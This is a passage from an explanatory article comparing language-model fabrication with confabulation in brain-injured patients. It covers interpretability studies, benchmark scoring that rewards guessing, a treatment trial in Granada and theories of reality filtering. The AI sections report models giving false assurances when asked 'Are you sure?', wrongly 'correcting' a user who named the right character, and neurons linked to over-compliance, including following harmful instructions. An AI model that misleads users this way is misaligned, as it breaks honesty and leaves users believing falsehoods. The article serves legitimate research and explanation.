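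This could explain why rejecting an invented title often leads to another. After the user disputes the title, the author's name is still in the context and the model still recognises it, so the refusal may stay suppressed. Neither team tested this by correcting a model. However, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each entity, and its answers tended towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" feature pushed them a little further towards "yes". If chat assistants share this tendency, asking them "Are you sure?" will often produce a false assurance, as it did in the Varghese exchange.

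A model may also carry signs of an error before it starts to answer. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that the chat version of Gemma 2B answered rather than refused, and found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. When one wrong answer was compared with one right answer, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same feature was active in news reports about undisclosed or unknown information. This suggests that the model's internal activity contained some information about its uncertainty, but it answered anyway. However, the feature is not accurate enough to serve as a simple rule for refusing, because it would also block many right answers.

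### Neurons that predict fabrication

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of fabrication in individual neurons, the basic computing units of a model. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the key words of each answer. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from as few neurons as possible.

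The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons. In Gemma 3 27B, it was right about 84% of the time on trivia, compared with 65% for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, it was right 96% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, it was right on only 43% of those questions, which is worse than guessing.

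For the causal test, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these "H-Neurons" by factors from 0 to 3 while the model was running. They measured four behaviours:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about the colour of a cat's feathers
- adopting false claims from a supplied text
- giving up a right answer when the user expressed doubt
- following harmful instructions

All four generally became more common as the researchers turned the neurons up and less common as they turned them down, though the rise was not always steady. In the smallest model, giving in to doubt first increased and then decreased. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or harmful.

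If a model mainly supplies what the conversation calls for, the same tendency could lead it both to invent an answer and to concede quickly when the user objects. A request for the founder's name calls for a name, and so does "It wasn't A," so the model would give up A and offer B. But the test of whether models give in used objections to correct answers, so it did not measure what a model writes after a user rejects a fabrication.

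The causal test also did not show that turning the neurons down makes ordinary answers more accurate, and a replication suggests it may not. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a modified version of the method to two Gemma models with four billion parameters. As in the original study, they could predict false answers from a handful of neurons. But when they switched off nine of these neurons in Gemma 3 4B, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons from the same layers.

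Fabrication may still have fallen, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If the change made the model decline a few questions it would otherwise have guessed at, both accuracy and fabrication could fall. Either way, the effect was small. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected across three sets of questions, 19 behaved much like others it had left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data reproduced only part of the list. It is therefore safer to treat H-Neurons as a convenient indicator of something spread across the model than as the place where fabrication happens.

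When Gao and colleagues chose their questions, they also did not separate those a model gets wrong with the same false answer ten times from those it gets wrong with ten different ones. The classifier treats these cases alike, although they are likely to respond differently to correction.

### When the right answer loses to a rival

A model can also fabricate when it does have the right answer, if something in the question points more strongly to a different one. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe this in terms of associations between parts of the input and parts of the output. (These are not the researchers behind *Task Matters*.) The strength of an association is

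Ψ = log [ P(output contains *o*, given that the input contains *s*) / P(output contains *o*) ].

Suppose a singer's name appears in 1% of a model's answers overall, but in 8% of its answers to prompts that mention a certain film. Then Ψ is log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. If the film made no difference, Ψ would be zero.

In one example, a model had to name a successful singer born in New York whose first name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be right, but the model wrote Elton John, who was not born there. The phrase "successful singer" and the letters "El" were associated with the more famous name strongly enough to outweigh the birthplace. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely. John wrote songs for the film, so mentioning it strengthened the association even though the sentence was a denial.

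Sun, Gai and colleagues distinguish two main cases. In the first, the model associates the question much more strongly with the false answer than with the true one, and makes the error confidently. In the second, which occurs with rare facts, the two associations are about equally strong, often because both are close to zero, and the random choice of tokens determines the answer. The researchers present this part of their work as an intuitive account, not a rigorous proof. It also assumes that the parts of a prompt act independently, which is rarely true of real language.

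The two cases suggest different outcomes after a denial. If no answer has a strong association, the model's next answer is another guess, and probably a replacement error. If one rival is dominant, the model may retain the error despite the denial, especially as the denial repeats the rival's name. But if it drops the rival, the right answer may be the next most likely, because the model has learned it.

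*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* gives a detailed example of a rival's effect. In this 2026 study, published on a personal blog, the author asked Claude models about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In the episode, Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit to watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. In a question typed on a phone, with several typos, the author correctly named Jerry as the one hiding his taste in television. Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the character was George. It also said George had a girlfriend called Gwen and attributed George's most famous line to Jerry.

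The table shows how often each model got the main character wrong when the author asked directly, and how often it wrongly corrected the typed question. None of the models had a search tool.

| Model | Direct question | Typed question that named Jerry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
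| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36, declining every time | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 clearly knew the right answer, since it gave it almost every time it was asked directly. But it failed to give that answer when the question was vague and badly typed, even though the question contained it. Sonnet 4.6 never produced the right answer by itself, naming George 20 times and another character, Elaine, 16 times, yet it never contradicted the user who supplied it. So the model that knew the fact was worse at accepting it from the user than the model that didn't. A model can override a right answer in its context, and may do so more easily when a question mentions the answer in passing than when the user gives an explicit correction.

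Whenever Opus 5 failed on the typed question, it named George instead of Jerry, but the girlfriend's name kept changing. Across their replies, the two Opus models called her Gwen, Celia, Tara and Sheila, and the reply with "Celia" had the main character right. Her name in the script is Cathy Tierney. George seems to be a strong rival to Jerry, while the girlfriend's names look like guesses that fill a gap. If a user rejected "Gwen", the model might well invent another name, but the blog's author did not test such follow-ups.

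These results come from one author and mostly one question. Opus 5 made two errors in 30 tries, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 22%, though its improvement over Opus 4.8 is too large for chance to explain. The author also tested other facts and found that answers about well-documented history and famous deaths in fiction stayed correct under the same messy phrasing. The author attributes the errors to stories that people retell more often in a false version than in the true one. This explanation is plausible for George, but the author could not check it without access to the training data.

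Jiang and colleagues found that neither confidence nor familiarity predicted which errors persisted after feedback. This is some evidence against a simple version of the idea, because a dominant rival should produce confident errors, probably about familiar subjects.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

None of this explains why models don't usually say "I don't know" when they lack an answer, even though developers train them to decline some questions. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI when they did the research, argue in their *Nature* article that the tests used to compare models favor answering over declining.

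Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, for example, guessing scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know".

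The same reasoning applies after a user rejects answer A. If the model has some small chance of being right with B, right-or-wrong grading still favours B over "I don't know". This extends the argument beyond the tests themselves, which mostly grade a model's first answer and have no user who objects.

Taking points away for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average if it answers. This is above zero only when

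*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3 points, *t* is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The preprint pairs this threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering at two levels of confidence. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Score if 40% likely to be right | Score if 80% likely to be right |
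|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce fabrication, they had the model answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no scoring rule. Each error rate is the difference between two published scores.

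| Model | Right answers | Right, with the check | Wrong answers | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds, but it also removed some right answers, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the model lower with the check than without it. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, all four models scored higher with the check. Like semantic entropy, the check misses consistent mistakes, so it should catch guesses like the birthdays but not a competing answer like George that the model gives every time.

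The researchers show that common tests reward guessing, and developers have obvious reasons to want high scores. But the researchers did not measure how much fabrication this causes or train any models under the different scoring rules. Pretraining would also produce false candidate answers whatever the tests rewarded.

Telling current models about the penalty helped somewhat. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the consistency check. But Kalai and colleagues found that with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The rule works only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. A model that puts its chances at 80% when it is right 60% of the time will follow the rule and answer under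 a 3-point penalty, losing an average of 0.6 points each time.

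## How patients confabulate and how they respond to correction

For more than a century, doctors have described confabulation, the sincere reporting of false memories, in people with brain damage. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes how patients who confabulate usually feel certain that they are right, resist correction and may act on their false memories.

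The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. Patients are alert, but their memory is far worse than any other mental ability. In patients who act on their confabulations, the causes doctors now report most often are head injury, encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) and a ruptured aneurysm (a weak bulge in a blood vessel) in the anterior communicating artery, beneath the frontal lobes (Schnider, 2013, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*).

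Schnider argues that in patients who act on their false memories, the location of the brain damage matters more than its cause. In every such patient with a well-defined injury, the damage affected the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets, or regions directly connected to it. This pattern holds only for that group. For confabulation of all kinds, Dalla Barba and La Corte, in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, count more than 20 brain areas where damage can precede it. Memory loss alone is not enough to cause confabulation, since many people with amnesia never confabulate.

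*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a typical case, C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. C said that he was 42 and that the year was 1976. He thought that Richard Nixon was President and Margaret Thatcher was Prime Minister, although Nixon resigned five years before Thatcher took office. In a later interview he named the president as "that jolly joker, Carter".

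Many of C's statements had once been true. He said he had been working as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had done that job three decades earlier. He also said he had recently married a girl in Lancaster, but he had long been separated from her. Other statements had no such basis. After about ten weeks in a London hospital, he told an interviewer that he had been there for two days and that he was near the coast of Essex.

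### Types of confabulation

In 1987 Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked ones, which patients produce in response to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones, which they produce without prompting. Clinicians still use these terms, but "provoked" covers rather different errors. It applies both to a patient who adds a wrong word when recalling a list and to one who, when asked about last night, describes a dinner that never happened.

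Schnider's group therefore proposed four forms. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, looked for them in 29 people in hospital with severe amnesia after a first brain injury. The table gives the number of patients who showed each form, out of those tested for it. The example of an intrusion is invented.

| Form | Meaning | Example | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
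| Intrusion | A wrong item in a memory test | Recalling "apple" from a list that did not include it | 9 of 27 |
| Momentary | A false memory told in conversation or in answer to a question | C saying that he had been in hospital for two days | 19 of 19 |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | A false memory that the patient acts on, in someone who is also disoriented | Preparing dinner for guests who are not coming | 10 of 29 |
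| Fantastic | A story that could not be true | Soldiers landing a helicopter in the garden to kill the patient, a spy | 1 of 29 |

The table counts patients as having intrusions only if they made more than four, because healthy people also make a few. It counts patients as having momentary confabulations if they gave even one false answer on a questionnaire, which helps explain why all 19 qualified.

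Some patients showed one form of confabulation strongly and another barely or not at all. One man made 20 intrusions in the word test but never acted on a false memory. Two of the behaviourally spontaneous confabulators made at most one intrusion each. The man with the spy stories gave 21 false answers to the questionnaire, more than anyone else, but made only one intrusion. Nahum and colleagues conclude that confabulation is not a single disorder that varies only in severity.

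The boundary between momentary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is less sharp. Patients who act on false memories generally talk about them too, and they gave an average of ten false answers on the questionnaire, compared with five for the other patients. Without the questions about date and place, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Classifying a patient as behaviourally spontaneous also depends on what staff see, so they may miss a patient who believes he is due at work but cannot get out of bed.

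### Acting on a false memory

One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, was in hospital after an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery ruptured. She was convinced she worked at the clinic, and repeatedly left her therapy sessions because she thought she had to see patients. Another, a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions involved in memory, searched desperately for her files because she believed she was expected in court.

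Both women had plenty of evidence against these beliefs. They were living in a hospital and attending therapy as patients. The psychiatrist never found her own patients when she went to look for them, and the lawyer never found the judges and colleagues she expected to meet. Both kept acting as if their expectations were correct. The evidence was mostly that expected things didn't happen, which corrects a belief less strongly than being told the truth, but it was there every day and didn't depend on anyone's word.

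Other patients kept their false beliefs even when the evidence against those beliefs was more direct. A man in Nahum and colleagues' study thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly in hospital. C believed that his brother had moved abroad and that they had not met for a long time, but his brother came to see him every week. C's amnesia may explain part of this, since he could have forgotten each visit, but it does not explain why he gave a reason for his brother's absence.

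Confabulated beliefs can be dangerous. Triviño and colleagues treated patients who were paralysed on one side but still tried to get up, go to work or do the housework. Staff had to restrain them to prevent falls, and had to supervise patients who could walk so that they did not leave.

### Questions with no answer

Clinicians often measure confabulation with an interview that the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba introduced in 1993. The Spanish version has 60 questions. Many are about things most people know, such as their address, what they ate the night before, what happened to the Twin Towers and what "bed" means. For others, the normal answer is "I don't know". These include what the person did on 13 March 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (there was no football World Cup that year) and what "adikapo", which is not a word, means. The score is the number of confabulated answers.

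Kopelman gave an English version to C and compared the results with those of earlier participants. AB, a woman with Korsakoff syndrome, confabulated freely like C but also had cancer. Clinicians judged that patient E, who had damage to both frontal lobes, did not confabulate. The last column shows the average results of two healthy people.

| Questions about | C | AB | Patient E | Healthy people |
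|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the person's life | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and place | 9 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the person | 7 | 4.8 | 7 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Events nobody would remember | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Facts almost nobody would know | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |

The top two rows show the scores that distinguish C from AB. On general knowledge, C gave fewer false answers than the healthy people. He answered that Marilyn Monroe had been assassinated, which Kopelman counts despite calling it an understandable error. Nahum and colleagues, however, write that healthy people normally give no confabulations in this interview. The two accounts probably differ because scorers disagree about which wrong answers are confabulations and which are just mistakes.

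C and AB gave more false answers than the healthy people when asked about events that nobody would remember, but so did patient E. In Nahum and colleagues' larger group, false answers to the "I don't know" questions were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately.

They also asked 25 patients about 15 things that do not exist, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Bleumont?" Twenty invented nothing, including four of the seven behaviourally spontaneous confabulators who took the test. So a patient can be wrongly convinced that they must be in court today and still say "I don't know" when asked about Bleumont.

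An old explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. The results give this some support, because patients who invented answers about non-existent things also tended to confabulate more in Dalla Barba's interview. But gap-filling cannot be the whole explanation, because most patients did not invent such answers.

### When other people object

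Relatives usually find that arguing does not help. Triviño and colleagues suggest several reasons. It is often hard to prove definitively that something did not happen, and some confabulations have a little real evidence behind them. Patients may trust their families less than they would trust a therapist. They may also defend a false memory with further claims, which can also be confabulations. An archived entry in StatPearls, a medical reference work, warns that contradicting patients may prolong confabulation as they try to explain their accounts.

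Triviño and colleagues suggest that feedback given only some of the time can help confabulations persist by reinforcing them. This is plausible, because patients get no consistent signal when people contradict them on some days and humour them on others. But the suggestion is their interpretation of clinical experience and two earlier case reports. Neither they nor StatPearls cite an experiment that compared consistent with inconsistent correction.

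In the first of those reports, from 2000, Dayus and Van den Broek treated a man who swore a great deal and also confabulated. They thought both problems came from a failure to monitor what he was saying. He learned to press a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and the therapists rewarded him each time. After 51 sessions over three months, he was swearing and confabulating less, although the training had not addressed his confabulations.

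Del Grosso and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2002 with a patient who had had herpes encephalitis. The patient kept a diary, and the therapists compared the confabulations in it with what had really happened. The patient improved after 76 sessions over three months but was also receiving ordinary cognitive rehabilitation, so it is unclear which treatment helped.

Neither report can rule out natural recovery. Spontaneous confabulation usually subsides within nine months to three years, according to Kopelman, and sometimes within weeks. A patient who improves during three months of treatment might have improved without it, so a convincing test needs a comparison group of similar patients whose treatment is delayed.

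### Nine sessions of systematic feedback

Triviño and colleagues ran such a test in Granada, Spain, with 20 patients who had been confabulating for at least three months. Ten started treatment immediately, with three sessions a week for three weeks. The other ten spent three weeks on a waiting list before starting. Half the patients had suffered strokes in the right side of the brain, and the rest had head injuries, ruptured aneurysms or other kinds of damage.

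Each treatment session went as follows:

1. The patient learned 12 items. Depending on the session, these were words and pictures, news stories and celebrities, or photographs and facts from the lives of the patient and the therapist. The patient saw some items, heard or read others and, in some sessions, had to imagine a few.
2. The therapist asked the patient to recall them, giving hints where necessary. The patient also had to say whether each item was something seen, heard or imagined, and whether it came from the therapist or from the patient.
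3. The therapist went through the right answers, the errors and the items the patient had not recalled, showing the original material again as proof.
4. After a ten-minute delay, the patient tried to recall the items again and received the same kind of feedback.

The therapist corrected every error and never gave patients the benefit of the doubt. Patients were also told to think before answering, and that not answering was better than guessing. The method depends on material the therapist has just shown, because this removes the difficulty that relatives face. If a patient recalls a dog that was not among the pictures, the therapist can show the pictures again.

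To measure the effect, the researchers ran the same three sessions before and after the treatment or waiting period, without feedback and using items that did not appear in the treatment. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

| | Confabulations | Right answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated group, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
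| Waiting group, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting group, after waiting | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Five of the waiting group, after later treatment | 11.0 | 39.2 | 22.6 |

Confabulations fell by nearly three quarters in the treated group, and right answers almost doubled. The patients left about as many items unanswered as before, despite the advice that silence was better than guessing, so they had not simply become more cautious.

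Triviño and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. The effect sizes were 2.85 for confabulations, 1.25 for right answers and 0.24 for unanswered items. These figures measure only the change within the treated group. The effect for confabulations is about 2.3, still very large, after accounting for the waiting group's change and dividing by the spread before treatment.

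The waiting group got slightly worse, and the researchers infer that patients confabulate more if they are left to do so. But the patients were taking the same test a second time. Vague familiarity with the questions might have encouraged them to answer ones they had previously skipped, and many of those extra answers would then have been wrong.

A more serious concern is that the test closely resembled the treatment, so the patients may have become good at this kind of test rather than learned to stop confabulating. Other measures suggest a wider benefit. In the 15 patients who eventually had the treatment, the average score on Dalla Barba's interview fell from 17.4 to 7.4. They also made fewer intrusions when recalling a word list, though they did not remember significantly more of the words. But the researchers did not repeat these tests at the end of the waiting period, so there are no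 untreated patients for comparison.

Relatives and therapists reported on everyday behaviour in both a treated group and a waiting group. Before treatment, all 20 patients acted on false memories, nearly all of them daily. Afterwards, nine of the ten treated patients had stopped and the tenth acted on them only occasionally, while all ten in the waiting group still did so daily when their wait ended. The relatives did not know that there was another group, but they could tell whether treatment had begun, and the therapists knew which group each patient was in.

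The trial has several other weaknesses:

- The hospital's head neuropsychologist assigned patients to the groups in sequence instead of at random. Later in the study, patients from the city of Granada went to the waiting group and those from other towns to the treated group.
- Five patients in the waiting group left hospital before they could be treated. All five completed the waiting period, so the main comparison still has ten patients on each side, but only half of the waiting group could show whether treatment helped them later.
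- The waiting group had no sessions with a therapist. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of systematic correction from that of attention, memory practice or the advice to think before answering.
- The researchers analysed the results from the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias, and registered the trial only after they had the results.

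Few patients were followed up. Three treated patients returned after three months and averaged 14.7 confabulations, compared with 8.1 for the whole group just after treatment, but three patients are too few to tell whether anyone had relapsed. One patient made none after nine months, and another made six after 18 months. That last patient is the only evidence for the claim that the effect lasted 18 months.

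The trial also excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, which left out most people with Korsakoff syndrome. It is still the best evidence that confabulating patients can respond to correction. An effect this large is unlikely to come entirely from how the researchers formed the groups, especially since the five patients who waited for treatment improved only once it started. We don't know which part of the treatment produced the effect.

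Triviño later led a larger study of the same treatment. Its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation*, lists it as completed with 57 participants but gives no results. The comparison groups were healthy people and brain-injured patients who did not confabulate, so the study can show how far treated patients remain from normal, but not how confabulating patients would have done without treatment.

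Other evidence is scarce. A systematic review by Brooks (2022), *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, found 13 studies of psychological and social treatments, with a total of 132 participants. Most were case studies, and most were of poor to moderate quality. In *Interventions for confabulation*, Francis, MacCallum and Pierce found 11 studies and also rated most of them poor.

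### Preventing errors instead of correcting them

Therapists who teach people with amnesia often try to avoid the need for correction. *When implicit learning fails* (Baddeley and Wilson, 1994) compared two ways of learning words from their opening letters, with participants including people with amnesia, healthy older people and healthy young people. In the "errorful" method, participants saw the start of a word and guessed how it continued. Someone who saw "BR" might guess "BROWN" and "BRING" before hearing that the word was "BREAD". In the "errorless" method, they received "BREAD" at once and had no chance to guess. The researchers then tested everyone nine times.

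The errorless method worked better, and it helped the people with amnesia most. All 16 of them learned more when they could not make mistakes.

Baddeley and Wilson explain this by distinguishing explicit memory, which is conscious recollection, from implicit memory, in which past experience affects behaviour without being recalled. A healthy person who has guessed "BROWN" can remember that it was wrong. A person with severe amnesia cannot, but having guessed the word still makes them more likely to think of it next time. The correction leaves a much weaker trace than the mistake, or none at all. Their analysis of the wrong words that people gave during the tests supported this explanation.

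These experiments studied amnesia, and a wrong guess that the researchers asked for is not a confabulation, because the person knows it is a guess. Most confabulating patients also have amnesia, so the results suggest why correcting them might fail, but do not show that it does.

Findings on errorless learning also seem to conflict with the Granada trial, in which therapists deliberately let patients confabulate so that they could correct the errors. But the two methods had different aims. Errorless learning teaches a particular fact or skill, such as a name or a route, and one wrong attempt can interfere with the next. The Granada patients had new material at every session and needed to retain a more careful way of answering, not the material itself. No one has compared the two methods in confabulating patients.

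Later work has extended errorless learning to Korsakoff syndrome, in which patients can often still learn skills although they remember few new facts. *The Use of an Errorless Learning Application to Support Re-Learning* concerns an app for relearning everyday activities. Feedback can still help patients learn skills. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 11 patients practised an unfamiliar way of coordinating their arms for two days. They learned and retained the movement when they received feedback, and learned less without it.

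## Theories of why patients' false memories survive contrary evidence

The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy to see patients had evidence every day that she no longer worked at the clinic. Theories of confabulation differ on why such evidence has so little effect. In some, the fault is in a fast signal that should mark a memory as out of date. In others, it is in the way patients search their memory, judge where a memory came from or place it in time. An older view is that patients invent something because they have nothing to report.

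The theories also address different questions. Schnider notes that most try to explain why patients give false answers, whereas Schnider's own theory, reality filtering, tries to explain why some patients lose track of present reality.

### Reality filtering

Healthy people often have thoughts that do not apply to the present. A retired teacher may think of a nine o'clock lesson and know at once that there is no lesson today. Schnider calls the process that makes this possible "reality filtering" and places it in area 13, at the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex. This region produces a signal when a memory that comes to mind does not apply to the present. Without the signal, the person takes the memory to be current. When the young lawyer thinks of a court hearing, no signal follows, so she starts looking for her files.

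Schnider's group tests the theory with a picture recognition task in two runs:

1. In the first run, people see a long series of drawings and have to say which ones are repeats. Familiarity is enough to answer, because only the repeats look familiar.
2. In the second run, which patients do 30 to 60 minutes later, the same drawings appear in a new order. People again have to pick out the repeats, but only those within this run. Every drawing now looks familiar, so they have to sense whether they saw it in this run or only in the first.

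The important mistake is a false positive in the second run, when someone says "yes" to a drawing that has not yet appeared in that run. Nahum and colleagues calculate a score for "temporal context confusion":

TCC = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁,

where FP is the number of false positives in each run and H is the number of repeats the person correctly recognises. Suppose a patient recognises 32 of the 40 repeats in both runs, but makes 4 false positives in the first run and 24 in the second. The score is 0.75 − 0.125, or about 0.63. In earlier studies, healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3. In the 2012 study, the ten patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52, and the other amnesic patients averaged 0.18.

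Healthy people make very few mistakes on the second run. Patients' scores returned to normal as they stopped confabulating and became oriented again, which suggests that the task measures something closely related to the disorder.

Schnider's group also recorded the brain's electrical activity in healthy people. In the first run, responses to new and repeated drawings differed about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the drawing appeared. In the second run, the drawings that patients get wrong, those appearing for the first time in that run, stood out much earlier. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, they did not produce the negative signal over the front of the head that all the other drawings produced. Schnider concludes that the brain separates current from outdated memories before the person recognises what the memory is. This could explain why patients are so convinced, since a memory would already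 seem to concern the present by the time they can think about it.

Dalla Barba and La Corte find it hard to see how the brain could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" so quickly. They also doubt that an experiment lasting minutes can explain confabulations about much older events. Schnider's theory partly answers the first objection, because the filter only has to register whether the memory applies now, not whether the dinner took place. But the brain would presumably need to identify something about the memory even to do that.

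The evidence from brain scans is mixed. Area 13 became active when healthy adults repeated the task. In *Get real* (Liverani, Freitas and colleagues, 2020), 22 healthy children aged 10 to 13 had more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex during the second run than the first. They also had more activity for first appearances than for repeats, but by about the same amount in both runs. Under the theory, the filter has a special role only for first appearances in the second run, so the difference should have been larger in that run.

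### Learning that an expected event no longer follows

Extinction is learning that an expected outcome no longer follows. A monkey that has found food under one of two objects will normally stop choosing that object once the food is gone. According to Schnider, monkeys with damage to area 13 have particular difficulty with this, while damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes does not have the same effect. Area 13 also contains many cells that fire when an expected reward does not arrive. Schnider proposes that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as outdated. On this account, the lawyer keeps expecting to meet judges and colleagues because he does not learn from their absence.

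Nahum, Ptak and colleagues (2009), in *Disorientation, confabulation, and extinction capacity*, tested this in 25 patients with brain injuries, five of whom acted on their confabulations. Patients saw two faces and had to predict which one would have a target on its nose. The target normally stayed with the same face. If it didn't appear there, it had moved to the other face, and the patient should have switched.

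The five patients learned which face had the target about as well as the others, but had significantly more trouble switching. Across all 25 patients, the ability to switch accounted for 66% of the variation in orientation (how well patients knew the date, where they were and why), compared with only 17% for the ability to learn the original association.

Nahum and colleagues used a similar task in 2012 with 29 patients, ten of whom had also been in the earlier study. After the target failed to appear, patients who acted on their confabulations chose the same face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. This time the groups also differed in learning the association, though by much less, so the problem may not be confined to extinction.

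Together, the switching errors and a test of delayed recall correctly classified all the patients who acted on confabulations and 89% of the others. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the two measures from a long list and tested them on the same patients.

These results are correlations, and an injury that damages area 13 could cause extinction failure and confabulation separately. A drug experiment that Schnider describes comes closer to testing cause and effect. Healthy people made more false positives on a difficult version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine. Dopamine is important in reward learning, so this supports a link between reward and the picture task, but it is not direct evidence that either is linked to confabulation.

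The theory does not explain why only a minority of people with typical orbitofrontal damage develop lasting reality confusion, or why almost all who do eventually recover. The picture task can also fail when patients with extremely severe amnesia remember nothing from the first run, because they then have nothing to confuse with the second. One cautious patient avoided false positives by saying that none of the drawings were repeats. He showed the usual pattern only after learning that correctly recognised repeats would count too.

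In *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*, Schnider, Nahum and Ptak (2017) apply the theory only to patients who act on their confabulations after sudden damage to a limited part of the brain, not to other forms of confabulation or to reality confusion in dementia.

### Searching memory and checking the result

Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval, the deliberate search for a memory. Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice proposed a similar account. In theories of this kind, answering "What did you do last night?" involves three processes:

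- Cue specification turns the question into a useful search, for example by recalling that last night was a Tuesday and that the patient was in hospital.
- A feeling of rightness arises with the memory that comes up, before any deliberate check.
- Later checking compares the memory with other knowledge. A patient who remembers cooking at home might realise that this is impossible after a month in hospital.

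If these processes fail, the patient can mistake the first idea that comes to mind for a true memory. Contrary evidence then has little effect, because the patient has no reason to check a memory that feels right.

Studies of patients with frontal damage support the idea that a memory can survive even when the search for it fails. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that followed up 16 events in patients' lives. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and did not use strategies to put them in order, but they described the events they did retrieve in as much detail as healthy people did. This evidence concerns frontal damage in general, however, and many such patients do not confabulate.

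Gilboa and colleagues found that confabulating patients also introduced more errors when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories. This is hard to explain by reality filtering, since a patient who gets a fairy tale wrong has not mistaken an old obligation for a current one.

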